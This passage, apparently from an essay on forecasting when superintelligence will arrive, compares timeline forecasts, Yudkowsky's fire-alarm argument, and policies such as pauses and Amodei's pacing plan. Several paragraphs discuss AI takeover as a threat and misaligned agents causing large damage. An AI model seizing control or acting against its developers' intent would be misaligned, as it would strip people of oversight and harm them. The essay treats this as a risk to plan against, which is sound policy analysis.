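| Ord | 2038 to about 2126 | 40% | 2% |
| Ord | Later | 10% | – |

Both hazard rates rise and then fall, as they would if developers opened drawers quickly for a few years and then slowed down.

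Kokotajlo's distribution also determines how far his median should move if AI does not reach his target. If AI has not reached it by January 2029 and he learns nothing else, he must remove the first 28% of the distribution and find the midpoint of the remaining 72%, which is just after January 2033. His median would have moved from 2030 to 2033 in about three years, and a journalist could report in each of those years that he had delayed his forecast again. If AI still has not reached the target by January 2033, he should give a 65% chance that it will take until after January 2037, up from 24% at the start.

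Ord thinks a policymaker who understood Kokotajlo's distribution might reasonably summarise it as having no idea when AI will arrive. He admits this summary undersells the information in the distribution, but prefers it to "four years", which almost everyone would hear as three to five. He also suspects that some disputes about timelines are not real disagreements. For example, if one person says that AI could transform the world within a few years and another says that it will more likely take ten to twenty, Ord's own distribution supports both statements.

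Forecasters still differ widely. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and the economist Ege Erdil each gave a probability distribution for when AI could replace people in 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped considerably. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's dates had moved later and Erdil's earlier. Ord suggests that averaging the three forecasts would be reasonable.

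### Forecasts that were too late

Forecasters have recently tended to underestimate AI. According to If Anyone Builds It, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI did so in July 2025. One miss is weak evidence, because about one in 43 events with a 2.3% chance should happen.

But this miss was part of a pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the following 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 were also too low, although critics had accused him at the time of believing the companies' hype. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but a forecaster who assumed that anything they promised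 within six months would take six to eighteen months would have been quite accurate.

The Forecasting Research Institute has also concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, but these results are for short-term questions. A forecaster can underestimate next year's test scores and still be right that superintelligence is decades away, if high scores are a small part of what it requires.

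### Forecasts that were too early

A different selection of forecasts gives the opposite result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent predictions. Five had been settled by September 2026, and only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The other four were wrong. Geoffrey Hinton had predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.

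Five predictions are too few for a reliable success rate, and the site deliberately picks the most prominent ones, which are likely to be the most extreme. It also counts near misses as misses. Amodei's prediction was probably off by months for his own company, where AI wrote over 80% of approved code by May 2026, whereas radiologists are still working years after Hinton's date. The two records are compatible because the boldest public claims gave dates that were too early, while the typical forecast was too late.

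Older predictions of human-level AI have a reputation for always putting it about the same number of years away. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when it would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction, and experts' predictions were much like everyone else's. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* also notes that predictions tend to cluster around 25 years away, regardless of when they are made.

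This pattern could result from bad forecasting or from a constant hazard rate. If AI had a 2.7% chance of arriving each year, the median arrival date would always be 25 years away, and every forecaster who said so would be right. The chance of it not arriving in the 70 years since the Dartmouth workshop would be about 14%, which is low but doesn't rule this out. The LessWrong post *hope function* argues that the drawer problem answers a common way of mocking past forecasts. The finding that experts and amateurs gave similar dates is harder to excuse, and suggests that the experts had little useful evidence about the distance.

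### Grading *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* shows how hard it can be to grade a forecast before its date. It described AI agents that fully automate programming and AI research during 2027. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s when it came out in April 2025, but many readers took the title as a prediction.

Early in 2026 the project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable quantities had advanced at roughly two thirds of the predicted pace. One of the scenario's important steps is AI that keeps learning after its initial training, which it dates to January 2027. Kokotajlo now expected developers to mostly solve this by January 2029 or 2030, though he called this very uncertain.

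HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian report based on an article in *The Guardian*, presented the project's new forecast of superintelligence in 2034 as a change of mind. One reader of the project's blog wrote that they trusted the project somewhat less because its forecast appeared to have moved from 2027 to 2031. Ord was similarly concerned that if 2027 passed without incident, people would treat everyone who had mentioned that year as discredited.

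By November 2026 the project again expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, because of METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace. Its scenario, which had looked several years too early in January, now seemed close to schedule. Naam's data on real research tasks at OpenAI are evidence against a 2027 arrival. The scenario's central prediction can't be checked until the end of 2027.

### What the changes reveal about the distance

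Other forecasters changed direction just as quickly. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy said AI agents did not work and would need another decade. Two months later he wrote that they were transforming his profession. Malcolm Murray, a co-author of the *International AI Safety Report*, told *The Guardian* that many people had lengthened their timelines during 2025 as they realised how uneven AI's performance was. In the first half of 2026, Wiblin shortened his by about a year.

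The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote in March 2026 that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that by November Christiano thought AI might take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz agrees that timelines should be shorter, but he thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less than 50%. He suspects that many people were making an update they should have made earlier, because the AI companies had been describing their faster progress for months before METR confirmed it.

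If forecasters knew the remaining distance well, their dates should change mainly when the speed of progress changes. But between 2021 and 2023 the Metaculus median for general AI fell from 28 years away to ten, while the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose steadily. The index began rising faster in 2024, yet the median date moved earlier by less than a year between 2023 and July 2026. Forecasters in 2021 may have expected slower progress than they got, but more probably ChatGPT and GPT-4 convinced them that much less work remained than they had thought, even though nobody had measured how much.

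Three years without general AI should have pushed the forecast date later, so an unchanged date doesn't mean that nothing happened. Faster progress may have roughly cancelled out the shift.

The reasons Wiblin gives for changing his forecast are mostly about speed and resources. Useful agents arrived about a year earlier than he had expected, AI companies' revenue grew much faster, Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research, and running models for longer turned out to be more affordable. He counts AI's continued trouble with messy real-world work as evidence for later dates. But he says he knows no better than he did a year ago how broad an AI's skills must be before it can improve itself without people. He still thinks a slower path to the mid-2030s is quite possible.

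As Fermi's team built the pile in Chicago, their successive predictions settled on layer 56. Forecasts for AI have moved closer to the present but have not settled on a date. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050, and a few months later Metaculus users gave 2032. Both groups had access to largely the same public evidence, and part of the difference comes from their definitions. Kokotajlo's and Ord's intervals are wide enough to include either date.

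## Would we see superintelligence coming?

In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that no unmistakable sign will appear a few years before AGI arrives. The same problem applies to superintelligence. If such a sign were certain to come, not knowing the distance to superintelligence would matter less, because people could wait for the sign instead of arguing about dates.

### The fire alarm argument

Yudkowsky compared the sign that people are waiting for to a fire alarm. His argument has five premises:

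1. A fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave. It is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, but everybody hears it and knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out.
2. Important technologies often seem decades away shortly before they appear, even to the people who go on to build them.
3. The date depends on what the best-informed people in the field know. Everyone else sees a larger gap than the one that remains.
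4. Researchers judge difficulty by the tools they have now, and the tools improve quickly. Yudkowsky estimated in 2017 that one computer science graduate could do in a week anything that the whole field could do with neural networks about five years earlier.
5. People can explain away any sign short of AGI itself. When Deep Blue won at chess, they learned mostly that a computer can play chess without general intelligence.

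He concludes that nothing will persuade everyone that AGI is ten, five or two years away, and that people who wait for general agreement will act too late. He accepts that there will be warning signs, but he expects people to keep disagreeing about what they mean. He took AlphaGo's victory at Go more seriously than Deep Blue's at chess, because AlphaGo's methods were more general. But he could not say whether it meant AGI was ten years away, because he had no records from many other planets showing how long AGI took to arrive after computers mastered Go.

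He also doubted that confident forecasts of distant AGI rested on any model of progress. At a conference, he asked a panel of AI experts who thought AGI was very far off to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One suggested unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other suggested scoring 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best score was then 50% to 60%, and within months a new method had reached about 70%. The panel's hesitation is weaker evidence than Yudkowsky suggests, because a researcher can be unsure which test AI will pass next and still have good reason to think many harder problems remain.

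In probability theory, the expected wait for an event can stay the same until it happens. If you roll a 20-sided die until you get a 1, you should expect to need 20 rolls, and you should still expect to need 20 more just before the roll that ends the game. AI research would give as little warning if superintelligence depended on one unpredictable discovery. If it depended on three, the research would be like a game that ends with the third 1. You would expect to need 60 rolls at the start, 40 after the first 1 and 20 after the second. You would see the end approaching, but only if you knew that three were enough. Yudkowsky expects that after each breakthrough researchers still won't know how many more they need.

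### People in a smoke-filled room

The first premise draws on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let white smoke into a room where people were filling in a questionnaire. According to a textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, 75% of the participants who sat alone reported the smoke. Only three of the eight three-person groups reported it, even after it had filled the room. If each group member had been as likely to act as a person sitting alone, about 98% of the groups would have reported it, since a group would fail to report it only if all three stayed silent (1 − 0.25³ ≈ 0.98).

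In another version, described in a Macmillan textbook, each participant sat with two actors, who glanced at the smoke and went back to their questionnaires. Only 10% of these participants reported the smoke. Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened, so everyone tries to appear calm, and each person takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts disputes much of this. Grace (2021) notes that participants who stayed in the room said they had not thought the smoke came from a fire. They guessed that it was steam, vapour from the air conditioning or, in two cases, a gas meant to make them answer truthfully. They may have been hiding their fear even from themselves, but another experiment by the same psychologists is harder to explain by embarrassment. Over an intercom, participants heard someone who seemed to be having a seizure, and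 the other listeners could not see their reactions. CNM reports that 85% went for help when they thought nobody else was listening, and 31% when they thought four others were. Participants who thought others were listening may have assumed that somebody else would act.

Real fire alarms often fail too. Grace describes a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment in which participants surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was ringing. In her view, groups usually respond to danger gradually. One person says something smells odd, another agrees, a third gets up to look, and concern grows or fades depending on what they find. If she is right, people can respond to AI without an alarm, as long as the evidence keeps getting clearer and a few of them are willing to risk embarrassment early.

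Some evidence from psychology supports her. In 2011, Fischer and colleagues combined more than a hundred studies of bystanders and found that the presence of other people made less difference when somebody clearly needed help, CNM reports. But this helps with AI only if the evidence becomes clear before AGI arrives, and Yudkowsky's historical cases are meant to show that it may not.

### Flight and fission

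Yudkowsky says Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, while the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* gives the prediction as a thousand years. Wilbur's own written account of the remark, quoted in Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years*, is that people would fly one day but that it would "not be within our lifetime". The thousand years come from Orville's later memory, and the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission gives both versions. The fifty years appear in a quotation from Wilbur that Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright (7 quotes)* prints without a source. The Evening Post's *The Brothers Wright* (1909) gives that figure some support. It reported a speech by the aviator C. S. Rolls at a London dinner attended by both brothers, in which he said they had once expected success to take fifty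 to a hundred years.

Whatever his exact words, Wilbur was badly wrong, because the brothers flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903. He had made a serious estimate, writing that they had "considered the progress made and the distance yet to go". Their glider was producing much less lift than their formula predicted because some of the figures in it were wrong, and the problem looked enormous until they made their own measurements.

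Outsiders' forecasts were far worse. In October 1903 the *New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years, based on how slowly birds had evolved wings. The Wrights flew 69 days later. This fits Yudkowsky's third premise well, since the newspaper's writers knew much less than the brothers did.

Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, opened a discussion on transmuting atoms at the British Association on 11 September 1933 (*Atomic Transmutation*, 1933). A press telegram in the Evening Star reported him as saying that experiments had proved hopes of releasing the atom's energy to be "moonshine" (*MARSH OF SCIENCE*, 1933). Fuller versions of the remark limit it to the methods and knowledge of the day, and that narrower claim was correct.

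Leo Szilard later recalled in *England 1933* that the idea of a nuclear chain reaction came to him on a walk through London that autumn, while he was thinking about Rutherford's statement. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog notes that the exact timing is disputed, and that he had the idea more than five years before anyone discovered fission. Other scientists were too dismissive of him, but Szilard did not yet know of a reaction that would work.

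Physicists discovered nuclear fission in uranium in December 1938 and soon saw that it might lead to a bomb. According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi what he thought of Szilard's idea of a chain reaction. Fermi answered "Nuts!" and explained that he meant it was a remote possibility, about 10%. Rabi objected that 10% was not remote. Yudkowsky describes the same estimate as 90% confidence that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. That makes Fermi sound more dismissive than he was, and the chain reaction's eventual success does not show that 10% was a bad estimate. Yudkowsky also believes Fermi said a year later that nuclear power was fifty years off, but admits he did not keep the source.

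By late 1942, Fermi could use his instrument readings to predict, to within a few layers of graphite, when his pile would start a chain reaction. Because the project was secret, almost nobody outside it could see this coming, and most of the world learned about nuclear weapons from the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945.

### Technologies that only looked close

All of these technologies arrived sooner than somebody expected. Technologies that arrived late or not at all, such as fusion power, could support the opposite lesson. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Google's sister company Waymo first opened driverless taxis to the general public in 2020, and only around Phoenix,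 Arizona.

A short calculation shows what would be needed to learn something from such cases. Suppose you give AGI a 10% chance of arriving within five years, and then hear the leading experts say that it is decades away. Suppose also that experts say this 90% of the time when the technology really is more than five years off. How much their opinion should reassure you depends on how often they say the same thing when it is near:

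| How often experts say "decades away" when the technology is within five years | Your chance of AGI within five years after hearing them |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% |
| 60% | 6.9% |
| 90% | 10% |

In the last row, the experts' opinion provides no evidence, because they would say the same thing either way. Yudkowsky thinks that AI is close to this row. His cases show that experts are sometimes wrong but not how often, because people remember these cases for the experts' mistakes. To estimate the error rate, someone would have to collect forecasts for many technologies without knowing in advance which ones succeeded.

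The same caution applies when experts say that a technology is close. Insiders said fusion and self-driving cars were coming soon when both still had a long way to go. History therefore gives good reason not to rely heavily on expert claims that a technology is near or far. This supports the weak claim that we cannot rule out either a near or a distant arrival, but it gives no reason to expect AGI early.

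### Whether people would recognise the arrival

People may still disagree about when superintelligence arrived, even after it has. Ord compares the arrival of AGI to hikers walking into a cloud, who could not name the moment they entered it. He writes in his essay for Forethought that even someone with a favourite definition of AGI might have trouble naming the year AI met it.

People already disagreed about whether AGI had arrived when the *Nature* article appeared in February 2026, and GPT-6 Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 in September gave them more to disagree about. Astra got an almost perfect score with OpenAI's own features, which people can cite if they count a model and its supporting software as one system, but it scored much lower on the standard harness, which lets people compare models on equal terms. Neither score settles whether AGI had arrived, as ARC Prize had warned when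 it launched the test.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in 2025 that AGI is not a milestone. They contrast it with the first nuclear weapons, whose success was obvious and had immediate consequences. In their view, AI changes the economy only as people build products with it and organisations learn to use them, which takes decades. If a company announced that it had built AGI, businesses and governments would therefore learn little about what to do next.

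That argument is persuasive for effects that depend on customers, but AI companies can use a new model in their own research almost immediately. If such a model could make AI research accelerate itself, it would matter greatly well before it affected economic statistics, even if nobody agreed to call it AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion depends on real-world obstacles also slowing AI research.

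Superintelligence should eventually be easier to recognise than AGI, because it would be well above human level. But nobody could realistically run DeepMind's test, which would occupy a whole research field for a decade. Observers would have to judge by achievements instead, such as an AI quickly solving many problems that whole research fields had failed to solve. They might not agree that a system was superintelligent until some time after it had met the definition.

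AGI could itself be the warning, if people recognised it and enough time passed before superintelligence. But Müller and Bostrom's respondents did not rule out a gap of only two years between the two. If people spent those years disputing whether AGI had arrived, they would get no useful warning from it.

### A gradual approach or a sharp threshold

Whether superintelligence comes with much notice depends partly on how AI improves. Yudkowsky gives substantial weight to a secret project that shows outsiders almost nothing until it succeeds, as the Manhattan Project did. Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades of visible change. The two pictures predict different observations:

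| What to observe | Gradual approach | Sharp threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Informed forecasts | Move closer together as the date approaches | Stay far apart until the end |
| AI's work outside AI companies | Spreads to more kinds of jobs each year | Remains limited until a missing ability appears |
| Speed of AI research | Rises steadily as AI does more of it | Changes little, then jumps within months |
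| Unreleased systems | Slightly better than public ones | Far better at one company |
| Arguments about whether AGI exists | Continue for years | End quickly |

The evidence so far is mixed. AI is taking over more research and people are already arguing about AGI, as we would expect if progress were gradual, but informed forecasts remain far apart. Several years of gradual progress would not rule out a jump, because progress could be slow and steady until feedback between AI and research becomes self-sustaining.

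Most of these observations might also fail to warn us, because the world could look much the same shortly before a sharp threshold as it would if superintelligence were decades away. The lack of dramatic signs is therefore reassuring only if we already have good reason to expect a gradual approach. Comparing companies' unreleased systems with public ones would be more informative, but outsiders can do that only if the companies let them.

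### The warnings of 2026

Yudkowsky predicted in 2017 that people's uncertainty would stay roughly the same until very near the end. Opinions have changed more than that suggests. Ord cites AI policy researcher Helen Toner, who observed that before ChatGPT, a "short" timeline to human-level AI meant something like ten to twenty years. Now many people with "long" timelines expect it in ten or twenty years. This looks like the gradual escalation Grace described. It also resembles one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, in which sober researchers start to say that AGI might be fifteen years away, and then ten, only when it is very close. He called that scenario implausibly specific, so it would be a mistake to treat the match as evidence that little time remains.

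The warnings also became more prominent in 2026, with an open letter in July and public statements by the heads of AI laboratories in September. Yudkowsky had expected the heads of major research groups to keep writing articles against such worries until the end. The statements count against that part of his prediction, although he allowed that more respected people would come to share his concerns. The statements fit Grace's account better, because each prominent person who speaks up makes it less embarrassing for the next to do so.

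These statements are still not a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense. A laboratory head knows more than most people about unreleased systems, but also has a commercial interest in making them sound powerful, so a sceptic can dismiss the warning. A fire alarm would also have to let everyone know that everyone else accepted it. In November, two months after the statements, even forecasters who follow AI closely and had seen the same estimate from METR still disagreed about whether a superhuman AI researcher was likely in 2027.

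## Planning without a date

People who agree that nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive still disagree about what to do. They have cited this uncertainty to argue for stopping AI development, preparing for many possible dates at once, concentrating on the next few years, and carrying on as before.

### Acting before the date is known

MIRI expects the date to stay about as uncertain as it is now until superintelligence is imminent or already exists. It concludes that policymakers who want to prevent superintelligence must act before they know how much time is left. Yudkowsky's fire-alarm argument leads to the same conclusion.

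This reasoning is sound for any precaution that takes years to prepare. Suppose a safeguard takes three years to build, and Ord's forecast for transformative AI is right. If work starts today, there is a 10% chance that AI arrives first. If governments wait five years for better evidence, the safeguard will be ready in eight years, and that chance rises to about a third. Waiting makes sense only if those five years are likely to produce evidence that would change the plan.

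Not knowing the date doesn't settle which precaution to take. Developing ways to slow AI down would waste little if superintelligence were fifty years away, whereas stopping AI research for fifty years could mean giving up a great deal. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. MIRI accepts that loss because it believes superintelligence would kill everyone. Somebody who thinks this very unlikely can agree with MIRI about the timing and still choose a much less drastic precaution.

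### Spreading the work across many dates

In his essay for Forethought, Ord warns against two mistakes. One is to pick whichever plausible date is most convenient. If a mayor hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, she should not plan as if it won't erupt, even though experts also consider it credible that it won't. The other is to wait for certainty, which would leave time only for hasty and blunt responses.

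Ord recommends hedging by preparing for early arrival somewhat more than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least ready for it. He thinks governments, universities and civil society do too little of this. People who already work on AI risk may do too much, and he thinks they undervalue projects that take five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field.

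His main example is a book, which he thinks takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving in that time. If AI's arrival would make the book useless, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. Assuming a one-year project is certain to finish in time, the book is the better choice if its impact would be more than 1.25 times as large (1 / 0.8).

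This comparison favours the book, because someone who finishes a one-year project can start another. The last column of the table compares a five-year project with five one-year projects in a row. It counts only projects that finish before AI arrives, and assumes that if AI has not yet arrived, the chance of it arriving in the next year is always the same.

| Chance that AI arrives within five years | Value a five-year project keeps | Impact needed to beat one one-year project | Impact needed to beat five in a row |
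|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 | 5 |
| 20% | 80% | 1.25 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 | 6.7 |

If we use Ord's 20%, the possibility of early arrival raises the requirement in the last column by only about a tenth, because the later short projects might also come too late. So the case for choosing the long project needs to be only slightly stronger than it would in a world without AI.

Urgency makes a larger difference, because Ord expects AI safety to attract more people later, which makes work that pays off now worth more. If this doubled the value of a project that finishes this year, a five-year project would need 2.5 times the impact of a one-year project instead of 1.25 times. Ord guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years should stay with it about half the time. He adds in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* that losing half of a project's value matters little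 if the project would otherwise have ten or a hundred times the impact of the alternative. Few people can estimate the impact of a book or a new institute that accurately, and an error in the estimate could easily matter more than the whole adjustment for AI's arrival date.

Ord wants somebody to work on each plausible period, with individuals specialising in the one that suits their position. Those who plan for later dates should rely less on present circumstances, because by 2035 the United States will have a different president, other companies may be leading in AI, and China may be making its own advanced chips.

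### Concentrating on early arrival

In the leading reply to Ord on the Effective Altruism Forum, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agrees that the date is very uncertain, but thinks most people should focus on early arrival anyway. He gives AI a 25% chance of fully automating its own research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He also argues that the same effort achieves more when it is aimed at early arrival, because fewer people are working on it, the world will have changed less before the work matters, and he expects early arrival to be more dangerous, which leaves more danger to remove. Finally, he thinks work aimed at early arrival is usually still useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival is less useful if AI comes early.

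Greenblatt's probabilities alone do not rule out long projects. With a 50% chance of arrival within five years, a five-year project needs twice the impact of a one-year project to be equally worthwhile, and Ord is thinking of projects with ten times the impact. Greenblatt's 50% is also for the automation of AI research, which could happen well before the transformative AI in Ord's forecast. Greenblatt's conclusion therefore depends mostly on leverage and on how well the work transfers.

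Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) examines the claim about leverage. Its two co-authors divide the value of preventing an AI takeover, in which AI seizes control from people, into two factors:

value of the work = reduction in the risk of takeover × value of the future without a takeover

Greenblatt's argument is mainly about the first factor. The second also depends on the date, because a world that avoids an AI takeover can still go badly, for example if a handful of people end up controlling everything. The co-authors each estimated the chances of avoiding four such failures and multiplied those chances together. One found that the future would be worth about 30% more if AI research became fully automated in 2035 instead of 2027, and the other found a gain of about 50%. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore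 do as much good as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

The co-authors think experienced researchers and policymakers could plausibly meet that condition, because in the 2027 case skilled people would be scarcer than money. They advise donors to think more about 2035, since new organisations need time before they can use large sums well. For people trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover, they favour dates more than ten years away. Greenblatt considers this work the best objection to his own view. None of these comparisons accounts for how likely each date is, and the co-authors admit they might have ranked the dates differently on another day.

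A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of Ord's Forethought essay also questions Greenblatt's claim about transfer, doubting that a focus on early arrival does so little harm if AI comes late. The reader points to companies such as Anthropic, which push the technology forward because they expect powerful AI soon and conclude that they should be among the leaders. This objection applies more to building AI than to the safety research Greenblatt has in mind.

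In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney takes a position between the two and suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile, the date by which the chance of arrival is 30%. That date is early 2029 on Kokotajlo's early 2026 distribution and about 2033 on Ord's. Like Ord, Delaney wants people to specialise, with staff at AI companies preparing for earlier dates and school pupils for later ones.

### Uncertainty as a reason to carry on

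In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued from the same ignorance for going ahead with AI. He compared it to the printing press, whose effects nobody could have foreseen when it was new. He wrote that human extinction caused by AI was a distant possibility, but so was every other particular future anyone could imagine. He also thought an unusually stable period of history was ending anyway, so people could not choose to keep things as they were.

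The blogger Scott Alexander replied within days that Cowen had committed what he called the safe uncertainty fallacy, arguing that because nobody knows what will happen, everything will be fine. If astronomers saw an enormous alien starship approaching Earth, nobody could predict what it would do, but this would not make it safe. Alexander added that people had long reasoned the same way about dates, taking ignorance about when AI would arrive to mean that it was far away.

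Alexander is right that ignorance is not evidence of safety, but it is not evidence of disaster either. His starship is frightening because we know its builders have far better technology than ours. Whether superintelligence would be more like the starship or the printing press depends on what such a system would do, and not knowing when it might arrive does not help us answer that.

A better version of Cowen's argument is that if nobody can foresee the effects of AI, nobody can foresee the effects of slowing it down either, and a badly designed slowdown could do more harm than good. This is a good reason to prefer reversible measures. It doesn't favour carrying on, because a government can lift a mistaken restriction, but people may be unable to undo the creation of a superintelligence.

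### Resilience instead of probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who expect AI to change the world over decades, think estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters have no comparable past events to count and no accepted theory to calculate from, so the numbers are mostly personal judgement. They recommend building resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from whatever AI does. Their suggestions include stronger cyber defences, protection for whistleblowers and better incident reporting, which would be useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few developers, because a failure at one of them could then affect everybody.

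Resilience works best against harms that a society can survive and learn from. Ord observes in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* that people first encountered weak versions of cars and guns, and learned from harms they could manage. If AI made five years of progress in one year, society might miss the failures that would have prompted better rules. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such a jump unlikely, so their policy also depends on a judgement of probability.

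Governments also cannot decide how much to spend on resilience without some idea of the odds. A cyber defence budget that is generous if AI advances slowly may be far too small if AI can attack every power grid within two years. Using ranges instead of single probabilities does not remove this need. Greenblatt, in a separate discussion of decision-making, objects that people who acted only when an action looked good under every plausible probability would never do anything. This is a problem for expensive measures, but much less so for those that are cheap and useful in any case, as many of Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestions are.

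### Rules tied to dates and rules tied to capabilities

Governments and companies can tie their rules to dates or to what AI systems can do. In 2023 more than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, according to ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*. A six-month limit is easy to check, but nobody had shown that six months would give safety researchers the time they needed. Instead of a pause that ends automatically, Ord prefers a moratorium, which lasts until society decides to lift it.

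A rule tied to capabilities does not require a forecast. It takes effect when a model reaches a stated level, whether in 2027 or 2057, and imposes little burden before then. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* explains that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires more safeguards as models reach certain thresholds. American officials also responded to capabilities in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after the officials found that it had abilities like those that had led to restrictions on two of Anthropic's models.

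### The proposals to pace development

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026) and asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools for doing so. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). They also acknowledged that no company is in a position to slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

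In September Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for an actual slowdown. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
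3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability.

How much developers would have to slow down depends on the distance that nobody knows. If a critical level is *n* years away at today's pace, and developers slow to a fraction *s* of that pace, they gain:

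extra years = *n* / *s* − *n*

To gain one year before AI reaches the critical level, developers must slow to a third of today's pace if that level is six months away, but only to 91% if it is ten years away. Amodei warned that within six to twelve months, misaligned AI agents (agents with goals their developers did not intend) could do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. If he is right, at least one critical level is close, and a mild slowdown would gain very little time before it.

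The extra time also helps only if developers know how to use it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully companies build and test their systems. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz agrees that good safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for superintelligence.

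Others object to who would set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed a slowdown. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

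### What the rules would have to measure

A rule tied to capabilities avoids the need for a date but not the need for a measure. Ord does not yet know where a moratorium should draw the line, and he mentions a ceiling on capability, a limit on yearly gains, and limits on the computing power or tokens that companies use for AI research. Each requires a different measurement:

| Rule | What inspectors must measure | Main difficulty |
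|---|---|---|
| Fixed pause | Time | The right length is unknown |
| Ceiling on capability | Whether a model is above a line | Scores depend on the test and its set-up |
| Limit on yearly gains | The size of each gain | Equal steps on a scale may not be equally important |
| Limit on computing power for AI research | Chips and their use | Better algorithms do more with the same chips |

A ceiling on AI capability requires the least precise measurement, because inspectors only have to tell whether one model is more capable than another. The 2023 open letter calling for a pause used GPT-4 as its ceiling, perhaps for this reason. But whoever sets a ceiling must put it below the level at which AI becomes dangerous, so they need some idea of where that level is. This is easier for a specific ability than for superintelligence. Testers can check whether a model can break into a particular network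 without knowing how far it is from outperforming a whole research field.

A limit on yearly gains is harder to define. If governments allowed ten points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), they would be assuming that the step from 170 to 180 is no more dangerous than the step from 130 to 140.

Any such rule could also take effect too late if inspectors saw only released products. According to Outlook India, Musk suggested that companies could keep new capabilities from the public while continuing their research. Amodei's evaluators would help because they could examine models before release. Ord acknowledges that a ceiling might also leave many developers just below it, ready to race ahead as soon as governments lifted it.

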